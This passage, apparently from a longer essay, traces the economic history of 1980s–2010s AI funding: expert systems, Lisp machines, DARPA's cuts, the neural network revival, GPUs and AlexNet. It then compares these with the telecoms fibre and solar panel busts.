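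Governments supplied much of the money. In the early 1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Histories usually put its budget at $850 million. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, co-wrote a 1983 book warning Americans that Japan might overtake them. The project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

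DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. About half the projects were in industry, and the initiative turned defence contractors into customers for AI companies. Phillips reports that the initiative gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI.

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records several of the industry's founders discussing what went wrong. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA had used the Japanese project as an excuse to get money for AI research it already wanted to continue. Brad Allen of Inference said that government spending had distorted the companies' idea of their market. Inference had revenue of a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were early adopters who wanted to see what the technology could do. Many then decided that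 it was too expensive or that they could build their own.

The hype helped the companies while it lasted. IntelliCorp raised $9 million by selling shares to the public in 1983, though it had made no profit since 1980. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that the promises made for AI were rarely kept but were essential to its funding. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, compares the unrealistic expectations to those of the dot-com boom.

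### General workstations catch up

The maker of a specialised computer can charge more while ordinary computers are much slower at the same task. But ordinary computers sell in far greater numbers, so their makers can spend more on improving them. If a specialised machine starts five times faster and ordinary ones double in speed every 18 months, the lead disappears in about three and a half years unless the specialised machine also improves. Symbolics improved its machines, but it was competing with much larger companies that could spend more on research.

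The price of a Symbolics Lisp machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists), and companies such as Lucid supplied Lisp for them. Phillips considers the Symbolics machine much better for a Lisp programmer, but it cost about twice as much as a Sun, which could also run the customer's other software. Many buyers therefore found the Sun good enough even before it matched the Lisp machine's speed.

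NASA, an early customer of Inference, found a way to use expert systems without Lisp machines. Inference's shell, ART, ran on Lisp machines, but NASA wanted to use it in a control centre that needed ordinary computers. NASA therefore built its own version, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to others. A company could then run rule-based programs on a desktop computer without buying a Lisp machine or an expensive shell.

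LMI went bankrupt in the spring of 1987, before DARPA's cuts could have had much effect. Symbolics lasted longer, but it had made its decline worse by signing ten-year office leases in 1986, expecting to grow. Its managers also disagreed about whether to develop new hardware or concentrate on current products. Its software eventually ran on a general-purpose processor from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) about as fast as it had on Symbolics' own chips.

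### Rules were hard to collect and expensive to maintain

DEC also had the most famous commercial expert system, XCON, which worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. By one estimate, XCON saved DEC $40 million over six years, nearly $7 million a year. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that maintaining it cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because DEC kept changing its products. If the two figures are comparable, maintenance used up about 40% of the savings. XCON was still worthwhile for a large manufacturer with many complicated orders, but a smaller one whose products changed as often might have lost money on such a system.

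Collecting the rules was also difficult. Experts often could not explain how they reached a decision, and programmers struggled to turn their explanations into rules. When Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take home, the answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

The companies selling shells had left this hardest part to their customers. Doug Lenat, an adviser to Inference, recalled that buyers of ART usually turned off its advanced features because they did not understand them. Teknowledge relied on people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford to build its successful applications. Phillips explains that consulting was a poor business for venture-funded companies because they had to hire more people to increase sales, whereas another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make.

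Some expert systems did very well. American Express hired Inference to build a system that would help its staff decide whether to approve unusual credit card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips reports a 45–67% annual return on the investment from higher productivity alone. Teknowledge built a program to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships that borrowed from General Motors' finance company. While the program was being tested, one dealership went bankrupt, which cost the lender $8 million. The team ran the program on the dealership's older accounts and found that it could have spotted the problem about a year earlier.

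These applications involved narrow decisions that a company made often and found expensive to get wrong. The industry needed thousands of companies that had such problems and could put the answers into practice. But corporate computing departments didn't want to support Lisp, which few of their programmers knew, and connecting an expert system to the company's databases took further work. Phillips concludes that customers deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s.

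### DARPA's cuts from 1987

In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts to AI within the Strategic Computing Initiative. He thought DARPA should concentrate on the most promising technologies and that AI was not one of them. A few military projects survived, including a pilot's assistant, an autonomous land vehicle and a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies.

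The companies' dependence on government made these cuts more damaging. DARPA's research money had made up a large part of the AI market, according to Phillips, and the companies with the closest links to the leading universities had been best at getting it. Inference had weaker links and had to look for commercial customers earlier. It also adapted ART to almost every type of computer. Phillips thinks this helped Inference survive when government orders declined.

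Not all the software companies failed when DARPA withdrew. IntelliCorp had its last profitable year in 1989, earning almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million. Its sales then suffered when it moved away from its main shell and confused its customers. Carnegie Group lost its defence business, 40% of its revenue, only in 1992, and later recovered enough to sell shares to the public. Government money seems to have determined how long a company had to find other customers, but not whether those customers existed.

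DARPA also returned to AI eventually. Feigenbaum recalled that Tony Tether, a later director, spent $300 million over several years on a personal assistant programme, and that the money went to machine learning. That was well over a decade after Schwartz's cuts, so it was probably not the same money moving to a new method.

### Whether hardware, money or the method was to blame

Cheaper general-purpose computers were the main cause of the Lisp machine makers' decline. Texas Instruments and Xerox were large enough to keep funding their machines, but they left the market too. Knight thought that even a better-managed Symbolics would probably have struggled against Sun's workstations and falling government purchases. Continued DARPA orders might have kept Symbolics alive for a few more years, but they would not have persuaded customers to pay twice as much for a machine that was losing its advantage.

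Hardware doesn't explain why expert system software companies struggled. Cheaper computers should have helped them, since their customers no longer had to buy Lisp machines. Companies that had built their products in Lisp had to rewrite them, which was costly. But Paul Harmon, who covered the industry in a newsletter, told the Computer History Museum that the market for expert system tools on mainframes and personal computers faded at about the same time. This suggests that the companies struggled because the rules were hard to build and maintain, and because demand was smaller than investors had expected.

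Several founders disagreed with Harmon about demand and blamed poor managers, products that were too hard to use and a failure to sell complete solutions. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp pointed out that business software from Oracle and SAP was also very hard to install, and customers paid consultants several times its price to do it. This is a good objection to blaming difficulty alone. The difference may be that almost every large company needed a database or an accounting system, while far fewer had a valuable decision that an expert could express in stable rules. Better management would probably have saved more of the companies, but I doubt it would have produced a general expert system industry anywhere near as large as forecast.

 

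Money mattered most to university research. According to the National Research Council, AI's growth had depended largely on public funding, and most of the federal share came from DARPA and other defence agencies. Schwartz's cuts may have made hand-written rules less attractive to young researchers, but work on the methods that replaced them had already begun. DARPA had resumed funding speech recognition in 1984, and neural networks had begun to revive in the mid-1980s.

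*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), by the AI researcher James Hendler, argued that the field could still prevent another collapse. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* quotes Hendler as saying that Britain's cuts of the 1970s had "a bow-wave effect that led to funding cuts across Europe". Earlier cuts could have contributed to the trouble of the late 1980s by leaving fewer researchers to develop a successor to expert systems. This is plausible for Europe but less convincing for the United States, where the main AI centres had kept most of their money.

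### What later software kept

Rule-based software survived best where the rules were already written down. Banks, insurers and government agencies have thick manuals of procedures, which a programmer can turn into rules without interviewing an expert. Harmon recalled that the vendors of these "business rule" systems were mostly old expert system companies. Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. Larger software companies could also build the technique into their own products. Feigenbaum remembered that visitors from Oracle attended a tutorial on expert systems in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon break that they could simply add the method to their database software.

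Configuration and scheduling programs also kept parts of the method. Trilogy, which former Stanford students founded in 1990, combined rules with other AI techniques to help salespeople put together valid orders, much as XCON had done for DEC. It wrote its software in C++, a widely used language, and supplied much of the knowledge itself. i2 Technologies, whose founder had worked in Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, sold software for planning factory production and supplies. Phillips gives its 1998 revenue as $362 million, nearly five times the sales of the whole expert system market in 1985. i2 succeeded partly because it waited until ordinary computers were fast enough to calculate how one change would affect an entire production plan.

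Ascent Technology, which came out of MIT's AI laboratory, made software that scheduled airport gates and staff. In its first airline product, the expert system was a small component, and most of the work was connecting it to the airline's other systems. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Ascent worked on DART, the military planning program that had survived DARPA's cuts.

Peter Hart's company, Syntelligence, spent years collecting expertise about financial risk. Hart said that after its sale, this knowledge stayed inside a private company and never returned to universities, so others had to work it out again. A method may therefore survive a downturn while much of what people built with it is lost.

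Lisp's automatic memory management, called garbage collection, spread much further than Lisp machines did. Without it, a programmer has to specify when the computer can reuse each piece of memory, and a mistake can crash the program or corrupt its data. Lisp had offered garbage collection since around 1960, and Lisp machines showed that it could be fast enough for a complete working environment. From 1995, Java made it familiar to mainstream programmers on ordinary processors. Most of these programmers never used Lisp and had no reason to think of garbage collection as a product of AI research.

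### Thinking Machines and the move to clusters

DARPA's response to the Fifth Generation project also included parallel computing, in which many processors work on parts of the same problem at once. Danny Hillis, from MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build such computers. Its first Connection Machine could have up to 65,536 simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction on different pieces of data. Hillis designed it for AI, but scientists also used the company's machines for simulations.

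Like Symbolics, the makers of parallel supercomputers sold few machines, while the makers of ordinary processors could spread development costs over millions of chips. Thinking Machines switched to standard workstation processors for its last big computer, the CM-5 of 1991, but still had to pay for the special network that connected them. Phillips records that both Thinking Machines and a competitor, Kendall Square Research, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

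In the same year, researchers at NASA connected 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network equipment and called the result Beowulf. Such a cluster passed data between processors more slowly than a purpose-built supercomputer, so it worked best when each processor could do a lot of calculation before it needed results from the others. But it was much cheaper, and its owner could install faster processors as they came on the market. Also in 1994, researchers and manufacturers agreed on a standard, MPI, for sending messages between processors. Scientists who wrote their programs for MPI could run them on a supercomputer or a cluster, so they no longer depended on one manufacturer staying in business.

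## Neural networks from 1987 to 2012: small grants and gaming chips

In the late 1980s, while expert systems were losing customers and DARPA's support, neural networks became popular again. Some money moved to them, but the enthusiasm faded within a few years. Neural networks remained a minor part of AI research until 2012, when one easily beat established image-recognition methods. In the intervening years, a few researchers kept improving them with modest funding, and companies making chips for video games unintentionally developed suitable hardware.

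### The revival of 1986

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing through it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the total determines its output. *Between the Booms*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, describes an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron. The US military funded this late-1950s machine, which had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights.

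In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights could not recognise certain patterns, or even learn to respond only when exactly one of two inputs was on. DARPA largely abandoned neural networks in favour of programs that reasoned with symbols.

A hidden layer of units between the inputs and the outputs removes this limit, but it makes the network harder to train because any of the weights could be responsible for a wrong answer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution, backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backward to calculate each unit's share of it.

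Their units had an output o that depended on the total weighted input x:

o = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This curve rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Earlier units had switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect and gave no clue about which way to adjust it. With a smooth curve, the computer can calculate how much each change would reduce the error. For an output unit that should have produced t, the correction signal is:

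δ = (t − o) × o × (1 − o)

For a hidden unit h, it is:

δₕ = oₕ × (1 − oₕ) × Σ (δₖ × wₕₖ)

The sum covers every unit k that receives a signal from h, and wₕₖ is the weight between them. The computer then changes each weight in proportion to the product of the signal passing through it and the δ of the unit it leads to. Suppose an output unit produces 0.8 when it should produce 1. Its δ is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. A hidden unit that produces 0.5 and connects only to that output unit, with a weight of 2, has a δ of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.032 × 2 = 0.016.

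Because o × (1 − o) is at most 0.25, the correction tends to shrink as it moves back through the layers. With weights of 1 and a single path, it falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after five layers. Networks with many layers therefore learned very slowly.

Several people had found the mathematics earlier. Paul Werbos worked out a similar technique in the early 1970s. By his own account, he asked for money in 1981 to apply it to neural networks but did not get it.

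### DARPA's study and its $33 million

By 1987 neural networks were fashionable. About 2,000 people attended a conference in San Diego that summer, and DARPA received almost 300 papers when it asked for research ideas. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes the national study that DARPA commissioned. Over five months, the study's panels heard about 250 presentations and reviewed 77 applications.

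Only four of the 77 were in practical use, all on personal computers. The most successful was a single artificial neuron that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. Another network, still experimental, could distinguish the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock with 90% accuracy. It had 60 inputs, at most 24 hidden units and two outputs, so it had fewer than 1,500 weights.

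The panels measured computers by how many connections they could process per second. Typical machines managed about 10 million, compared with a billion for a fly's nervous system. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

The study's members recommended spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988, DARPA announced only $33 million over 17 months and said it would look at the results before deciding whether to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That is about $23 million a year, less than half the recommended rate. Much of the money was for comparing neural networks with statistical classifiers on speed, accuracy and cost, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*.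 The test problems included sonar, continuous speech and the recognition of military targets.

DARPA therefore cut funding for expert systems and started a neural network programme at almost the same time. This is the closest AI's early funding history comes to a redirection, but the cuts did not create the new method. Backpropagation was in print before Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office, and a different office, for tactical technology, commissioned the study. Few expert system specialists switched to neural networks. Communications of the ACM places the revival largely outside the leading AI departments, among psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers.

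Neural networks also attracted private money. According to a report from the period, reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, more than 100 companies were working on them, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu.

### Who paid during the lean years

The boom did not last. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was fashionable in academia by the 1990s. Communications of the ACM gives a milder account: computer scientists in the mid-1990s still found neural networks new and exciting, but the field remained marginal until the 2010s. The standard AI textbook of 1995 gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

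Neural networks needed more computing power and training data than most researchers had. Other statistical methods, such as support vector machines, were easier to train and often did as well or better on small datasets, so young researchers had little reason to choose neural networks.

Bell Laboratories gave neural networks their first prominent commercial success. From the mid-1980s, its researchers worked on reading handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by ZIP code. Yann LeCun developed a convolutional network for the task. The network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it has far fewer weights to train and can learn to detect a pen stroke once instead of separately for each place the stroke might appear. In 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines.

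Cheque reading proved that neural networks could earn money on 1990s computers, but it was a narrow use and did not lead to a large industry. Most of the longer-term work took place in universities. Hinton was in Toronto, LeCun later moved to New York University, Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, and Jürgen Schmidhuber led a group in Lugano, Switzerland. Their universities paid them whether or not neural networks were popular.

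Canada added a little dedicated money through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds groups of researchers from different universities. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship that let him continue his research while teaching. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). The programme received about $10 million over ten years, mostly from taxpayers.

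A million dollars a year was less than a twentieth of the annual rate that DARPA had announced in 1988, even before adjusting for inflation. But CIFAR offered longer support, funding its programmes for five years and renewing most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists this programme's renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. DARPA had wanted results in 17 months, whereas Hinton's group had eight years before its best-known success.

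Long-term research funding can depend on a single government. Ontario agreed in 2018 to give CIFAR $4 million a year for five years, but stopped after the first payment (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019). By then neural network research no longer needed the money, but a similar decision in 2005 could have done it more damage.

CIFAR's part is easy to overstate because much of the story comes from the institute and the people it funded. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also built successful networks and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. Deep learning, as researchers came to call the use of networks with many layers, would probably have survived without CIFAR, though with fewer people, and its successes might have come some years later.

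### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

An ordinary processor can follow long, complicated sequences of instructions quickly, but only a few at a time. To display a video game, a computer must work out the colour of millions of points on the screen dozens of times a second, and the calculation for one point rarely depends on the result for another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) therefore has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that do the same calculation on different data at once.

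Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. If 1,000 units each send a signal to 1,000 others, the computer has to do a million multiplications and add up the results. Training on 100 examples at once raises that to 100 million multiplications. Few of them depend on others in the same layer, so a GPU can do many at once. A GPU also moves data in and out of its memory faster than an ordinary processor, which would spend much of its time waiting for weights to arrive.

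At first, researchers had to present their calculations to the GPU as graphics, for instance by storing the weights as an image. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported that a GPU ran a neural network about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Two years later, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft found a smaller gain of three to four times for training convolutional networks. They had also reorganised the program for an ordinary processor, which alone made it two and a half to three times as fast. Some of the large speed-ups reported in this period may therefore partly reflect slow programs on the ordinary processors used for comparison.

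In 2007 Nvidia, a leading GPU maker, released CUDA, which let programmers use its chips for general calculation without having to express the work as graphics operations. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported in 2009 that GPUs could train large networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

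These gains let small groups attempt more. In the same year, Hinton and two graduate students worked on speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system that a large company had been developing for more than a decade. The neural network took over matching sounds to states, but for some years the older method, the hidden Markov model, still combined the states into words.

### AlexNet

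The result that persuaded most of the field came from ImageNet, an annual image recognition competition. The organisers supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment. A program had five guesses for each test photograph and got it wrong only if all five were incorrect.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It had eight layers and 60 million weights. They trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. The network did not fit in one card's memory, so Krizhevsky split it across both. Training took five to six days.

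Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. They averaged the answers of seven networks, so this took more computing than one week on two cards. But a single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would also have won easily. The losing programs used specialised methods that experts had refined for years.

Other researchers could copy the approach at once, because the photographs and graphics cards were easy to get. A later experiment showed how much cheaper the hardware had become. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. That team's paper mentions three machines, so the difference is probably smaller than Hooker suggests, though still very large.

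### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Most of the components, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers took about two more decades to accept them. She attributes much of this delay to processors that were poorly suited to the necessary arithmetic.

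Hooker notes that specialised chips for neural networks existed in the 1980s and 1990s, including some at Bell Laboratories. They were too expensive to keep improving without a large consumer market. She cites an estimate that developing a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. CIFAR's ten-year budget for neural networks could not have covered that. Software was also a problem, since AI researchers mostly used Lisp and Prolog, which were awkward for neural networks.

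One way to test her argument is to estimate how long AlexNet would have taken to train on the computers of 1988. The network needs about 0.7 billion multiplications to classify one photograph, and roughly three times as many to learn from it. Krizhevsky's program went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so training took around 230,000 trillion multiplications. The table shows how long that would take at the speeds MIT Lincoln Laboratory listed, some of which were projections.

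| Computer | Connections per second | Approximate time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics Lisp machine | 35,000 | 200,000 years |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 30,000 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 13 million | 560 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million | 145 years |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine | 120 million | 60 years |

Most of these machines also could not hold 60 million weights. No plausible amount of research funding could have produced AlexNet in 1988, which strongly supports Hooker's claim that hardware held the method back. The Lisp machine, which companies had built for the dominant method of the 1980s, was seven times slower at neural networks than an ordinary workstation.

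A sceptic could reply that hardware was only one of several things missing. The applications in DARPA's study used only a small part of the computing power already available, and the study forecast no major hardware bottleneck for at least five years if development was balanced. If researchers were not using the computers they had, faster ones alone would not have helped. ImageNet's photographs were just as necessary, and nobody could have collected so many before people began putting them on the web.

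The training method also needed work. AlexNet replaced the smooth curve of 1986 with a simpler rule that leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the correction signal no longer shrinks at every active unit. In a test on a smaller network, this made training six times as fast. The team also switched off a random half of the units in some layers during training, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples. These ideas came from people who had kept working on neural networks, and a better chip would not have produced them.

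A rich company could train a large network without GPUs, as Google did with 16,000 cores, so gaming chips may have mattered more for who made the breakthrough than for whether it happened. If a GPU was 20 to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a small group without GPUs would have had to wait another six to nine years for ordinary processors to catch up. The wait would probably have been longer, because ordinary processors were by then improving more slowly.

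Hooker argues that a breakthrough needs several things to come together and that a single missing one can prevent it. These objections weaken the stronger claim that hardware alone decided the matter, which she does not quite make. She is less convincing on the idea that the winner was not the best method, because neural networks won on accuracy in an open competition and the other teams could have bought the same graphics cards. A better method may have existed that nobody could test because it needed a different kind of chip, but Hooker acknowledges that such alternatives are hard to assess. She is more concerned about the present, when companies design chips specifically for today's neural networks.

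### What a change of method needed

Neural networks could take over in 2012 because researchers had kept working on them and gamers had already paid for the hardware. If Hinton, LeCun and the others had left the field in the 1990s, few people would have known how to train a deep network when cheap GPUs arrived. Without GPUs, those researchers could have tested their good ideas only on small problems, much as they had in 1988. DARPA's $33 million came when the hardware was thousands of times too slow, whereas CIFAR was still renewing its much smaller grants when the hardware became fast enough.

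This suggests that a downturn would turn AI toward a new method only under two conditions. Researchers must already be working on the method with funding that does not depend on quick results, and another market must have paid for hardware that suits it. The second condition might be unnecessary for a method that needs little computing, as IBM's early work on statistical translation did by today's standards. It is much harder to avoid for a method that shows its advantage only at a large scale, because investors would have to pay for the chips before seeing the results.

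The decline of expert systems left AI without a dominant approach, and according to Communications of the ACM, the loss of faith in them made room for new ideas. Researchers pursued many methods, including genetic algorithms, insect-like robots and Bayesian networks, and for more than twenty years neural networks were only one of them. The decline did not supply the long-term funding or the chips that neural networks needed.

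## Telecoms fibre and solar panels: two busts outside AI

Neural networks benefited from chips that gamers had already paid for. An investment bust can have a similar effect, because bankrupt companies leave behind equipment that others can buy or rent cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2000, cheap fibre helped newcomers who needed to send a lot of data over long distances. But when ordinary solar panels became cheap around 2010, most newcomers developing other kinds of panel failed.

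### How debt paid for the fibre

Optical fibres are thin strands of glass that carry data as flashes of laser light. Until the mid-1990s, a few large phone companies and government monopolies owned nearly all the long-distance networks. Governments then let in competitors, as the United States did with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002), the new companies spent $50 billion or more on their networks within a few years.

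They borrowed much of this money. Global Crossing raised $750 million in 70 days for its first Atlantic cable, and Level 3 raised a reported $6.5 billion before it had switched on any fibre. Many of the lenders were high-yield funds, which buy the bonds of risky companies. The fund manager Rob Gensler told the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, at its *En Banc Hearing* (2002) that over 30% of these funds' new money went into telecoms at the peak. American carriers normally spent about 20% of their revenue on equipment and networks, but this rose to nearly 40% during the boom.

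Equipment makers also lent customers money to buy their products, much as Broadcom later guaranteed the loans behind Anthropic's chips. By 2000, Lucent, one of the largest, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing.

Internet traffic grew tenfold in 1995 and again in 1996, after the first easy-to-use web browsers appeared, and many companies planned as if this would continue. At that rate, traffic would have grown 10,000-fold in four years. But from 1997 it only roughly doubled each year, or about 16-fold over four years.

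The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who had noticed the slower growth at the time, blames the mistake on business plans that wilfully ignored real demand. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) are more forgiving in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, pointing out that simultaneous changes in technology and regulation made the market very hard to forecast. That could excuse many wrong forecasts, but hardly one that contradicted the available traffic figures.

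Supply, meanwhile, grew faster than demand. By Odlyzko's figures, the length of American long-distance fibre increased fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Engineers had also learned to send several colours of light through one fibre at once, each with its own data, and to flash the lasers faster. By 2002, a single fibre with the best equipment could carry more traffic than the world's entire communications network had carried in 1994.

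### Unused fibre and bankrupt carriers

In 2000, ten of the largest American networks together had about 40 fibres in use and another 570 in reserve, so they were using less than 7%. Other estimates depend on what people counted. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that 95% of the fibre under cities was "dark", or unused, while Channel Futures (2001) gave 80% for fibre between the 12 largest American cities. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that 10% of fibres carried traffic and that these used 10% of the colours of light they could carry. If so, the networks were using about 1% of their potential capacity.

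These figures exaggerate the waste. Digging a trench is expensive but extra fibres are cheap, so a sensible carrier would lay up to 432 in one cable to avoid digging again. It could then add the costly equipment at each end as customers arrived. According to Light Reading, fibre makers argued that capacity with this equipment installed was much closer to demand.

Even so, prices collapsed. In 1997, a standard connection between New York and London cost about $14 million upfront, plus annual fees. By 2002 it cost $350,000, a fall of 97.5%. *Beyond the Turmoil* (Gerena) reports that the price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002. In the year to mid-2004, average prices in Europe and the United States fell by about another half, although traffic more than doubled. Wired (2004) called this disappointing for the industry.

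Prices could fall so far because a carrier that has already built its network can serve another customer at little extra cost. If it needs cash to pay interest, it is better off selling at almost any price than not selling. Bankruptcy can make this worse for competitors, since a company that has shed its debts can charge less than one still paying its own.

Global Crossing, Williams Communications and Net2000 filed for bankruptcy. WorldCom followed on July 21, 2002, in what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in history, according to the Associated Press. It had also misreported $3.8 billion of expenses, so too much fibre was not its only problem. Later that month, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the U.S. Senate that 23 companies providing wired or fixed wireless services had gone bankrupt since November 2001. Investors lost their money, but the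 networks continued to operate and nearly all the companies' customers kept their service.

### Who used the cheap capacity

Some small carriers benefited immediately. US LEC, a phone and data company in North Carolina, expanded into new areas by leasing cheap capacity, and moved customers to its own lines only when it had enough customers to make the move profitable. Others bought whole networks from bankrupt owners. Gerena quotes the telecoms researcher Robert Atkinson saying that companies could buy assets "for one cent on the dollar".

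Internet companies that sent a lot of data were the next to benefit. Google was recruiting people to buy dark fibre by early 2005, the year YouTube started, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Cheap long-distance capacity made such services less expensive to run, but online video also needed high-speed connections to homes, which fewer than 10% of American homes had in 2002. The surplus fibre ran between cities, so phone and cable companies still had to upgrade the lines to customers' houses.

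Much of the old fibre was never used. A cable is only useful if it runs where somebody needs it, and Communications of the ACM later described companies laying new fibre while miles of cable from the 1990s had never been connected to anything.

Carriers still used fibre to carry data over long distances after the bust, and the survivors bought the networks of those that failed. In the terms used for AI, this was consolidation among the carriers, and it made redirection easier for the companies that bought their services.

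### What the crash cost Bell Labs

The crash was worst for equipment makers. Carriers with too much capacity had little reason to order more equipment, although total revenue from telecoms services was still rising. Powell warned at the 2002 hearing that some of these manufacturers were central to the industry's research and development, so a long shortage of cash could do lasting damage.

Lucent had owned Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, since separating from AT&T in 1996. Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $8.5 billion in 2003, partly because it had split off some of its businesses. Its research and development spending fell from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. Most of this money had gone to developing products, so the figures don't show how much basic research Lucent lost. But in 2008 *Nature* reported that only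 four scientists remained in Bell Labs' basic physics department.

The bust caused only part of this damage. AT&T's regulated telephone monopoly had funded decades of research at Bell Labs, but that monopoly ended in 1984. Without it, the lab's owner would probably have cut long-term research even if there had been no bust, though more slowly.

AT&T, which had kept some of the researchers in its own laboratory, was also cutting back. Yann LeCun, who had developed the network for reading handwritten digits, and Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented support vector machines, both left in 2002. LeCun was at New York University by the following year. Their work continued, but AT&T was no longer a major centre of research on either method.

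### The bet against silicon panels

Most solar panels are made from silicon, which manufacturers purify, grow into crystals and cut into thin wafers. In the mid-2000s, subsidies in Germany and elsewhere raised demand for purified silicon above what factories could produce. By 2008, the price for immediate delivery had risen above $400 a kilogram.

This made thin-film panels look attractive. Factories make them by depositing a layer of material only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on glass or metal. Several start-ups, including Nanosolar, Miasole and Solyndra, chose a mixture of copper, indium, gallium and selenium known as CIGS. They hoped to make panels that were lighter, more flexible and cheaper than silicon ones.

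High silicon prices encouraged manufacturers to build more purification plants. When these opened, the price fell, reaching about $20 a kilogram by 2012. A standard panel in 2008 needed very roughly 8 grams of silicon for each watt of power. That silicon would have cost $3.20 a watt at $400 a kilogram, but only 16 cents at $20. The real saving was smaller because most panel makers had bought silicon under long contracts at lower prices. Still, thin film had lost much of its expected advantage.

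Chinese companies were also building huge panel factories with techniques the chip industry had already refined. The price of a standard panel fell from about $4 a watt in 2008 to less than $1 in 2012. Thin-film companies still trying to get their first factories working had to match a price that dropped every few months.

Solyndra made its panels from rows of glass tubes coated with CIGS. The tubes could catch light from any direction, including light reflected from a white roof, and installers didn't need to tilt them or anchor them heavily against the wind. But making the tubes required special machinery, so the company needed a lot of money before it could produce them in volume. It received a US government loan guarantee of about $500 million and filed for bankruptcy in 2011.

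First Solar is the best-known exception. Its thin-film panels used cadmium telluride and converted less sunlight into electricity than good silicon ones, but they were cheap to make. The Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, had backed the company for years before it went public in late 2006. By the end of 2008, before silicon panels became cheap, First Solar had large factories and could make panels for less than $1 a watt. It also built solar power plants, which gave it a market for its panels. Its survival suggests that a rival method can withstand a price collapse if it reaches mass production first.

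Silicon companies that had thrived during the boom failed too. Q-Cells of Germany became insolvent in 2012 and Suntech of China in 2013. Silicon remained the dominant method, and buyers took advantage of the low prices. The world installed about 30 gigawatts of solar panels in 2012, up from about 7 in 2008.

### What venture investors lost

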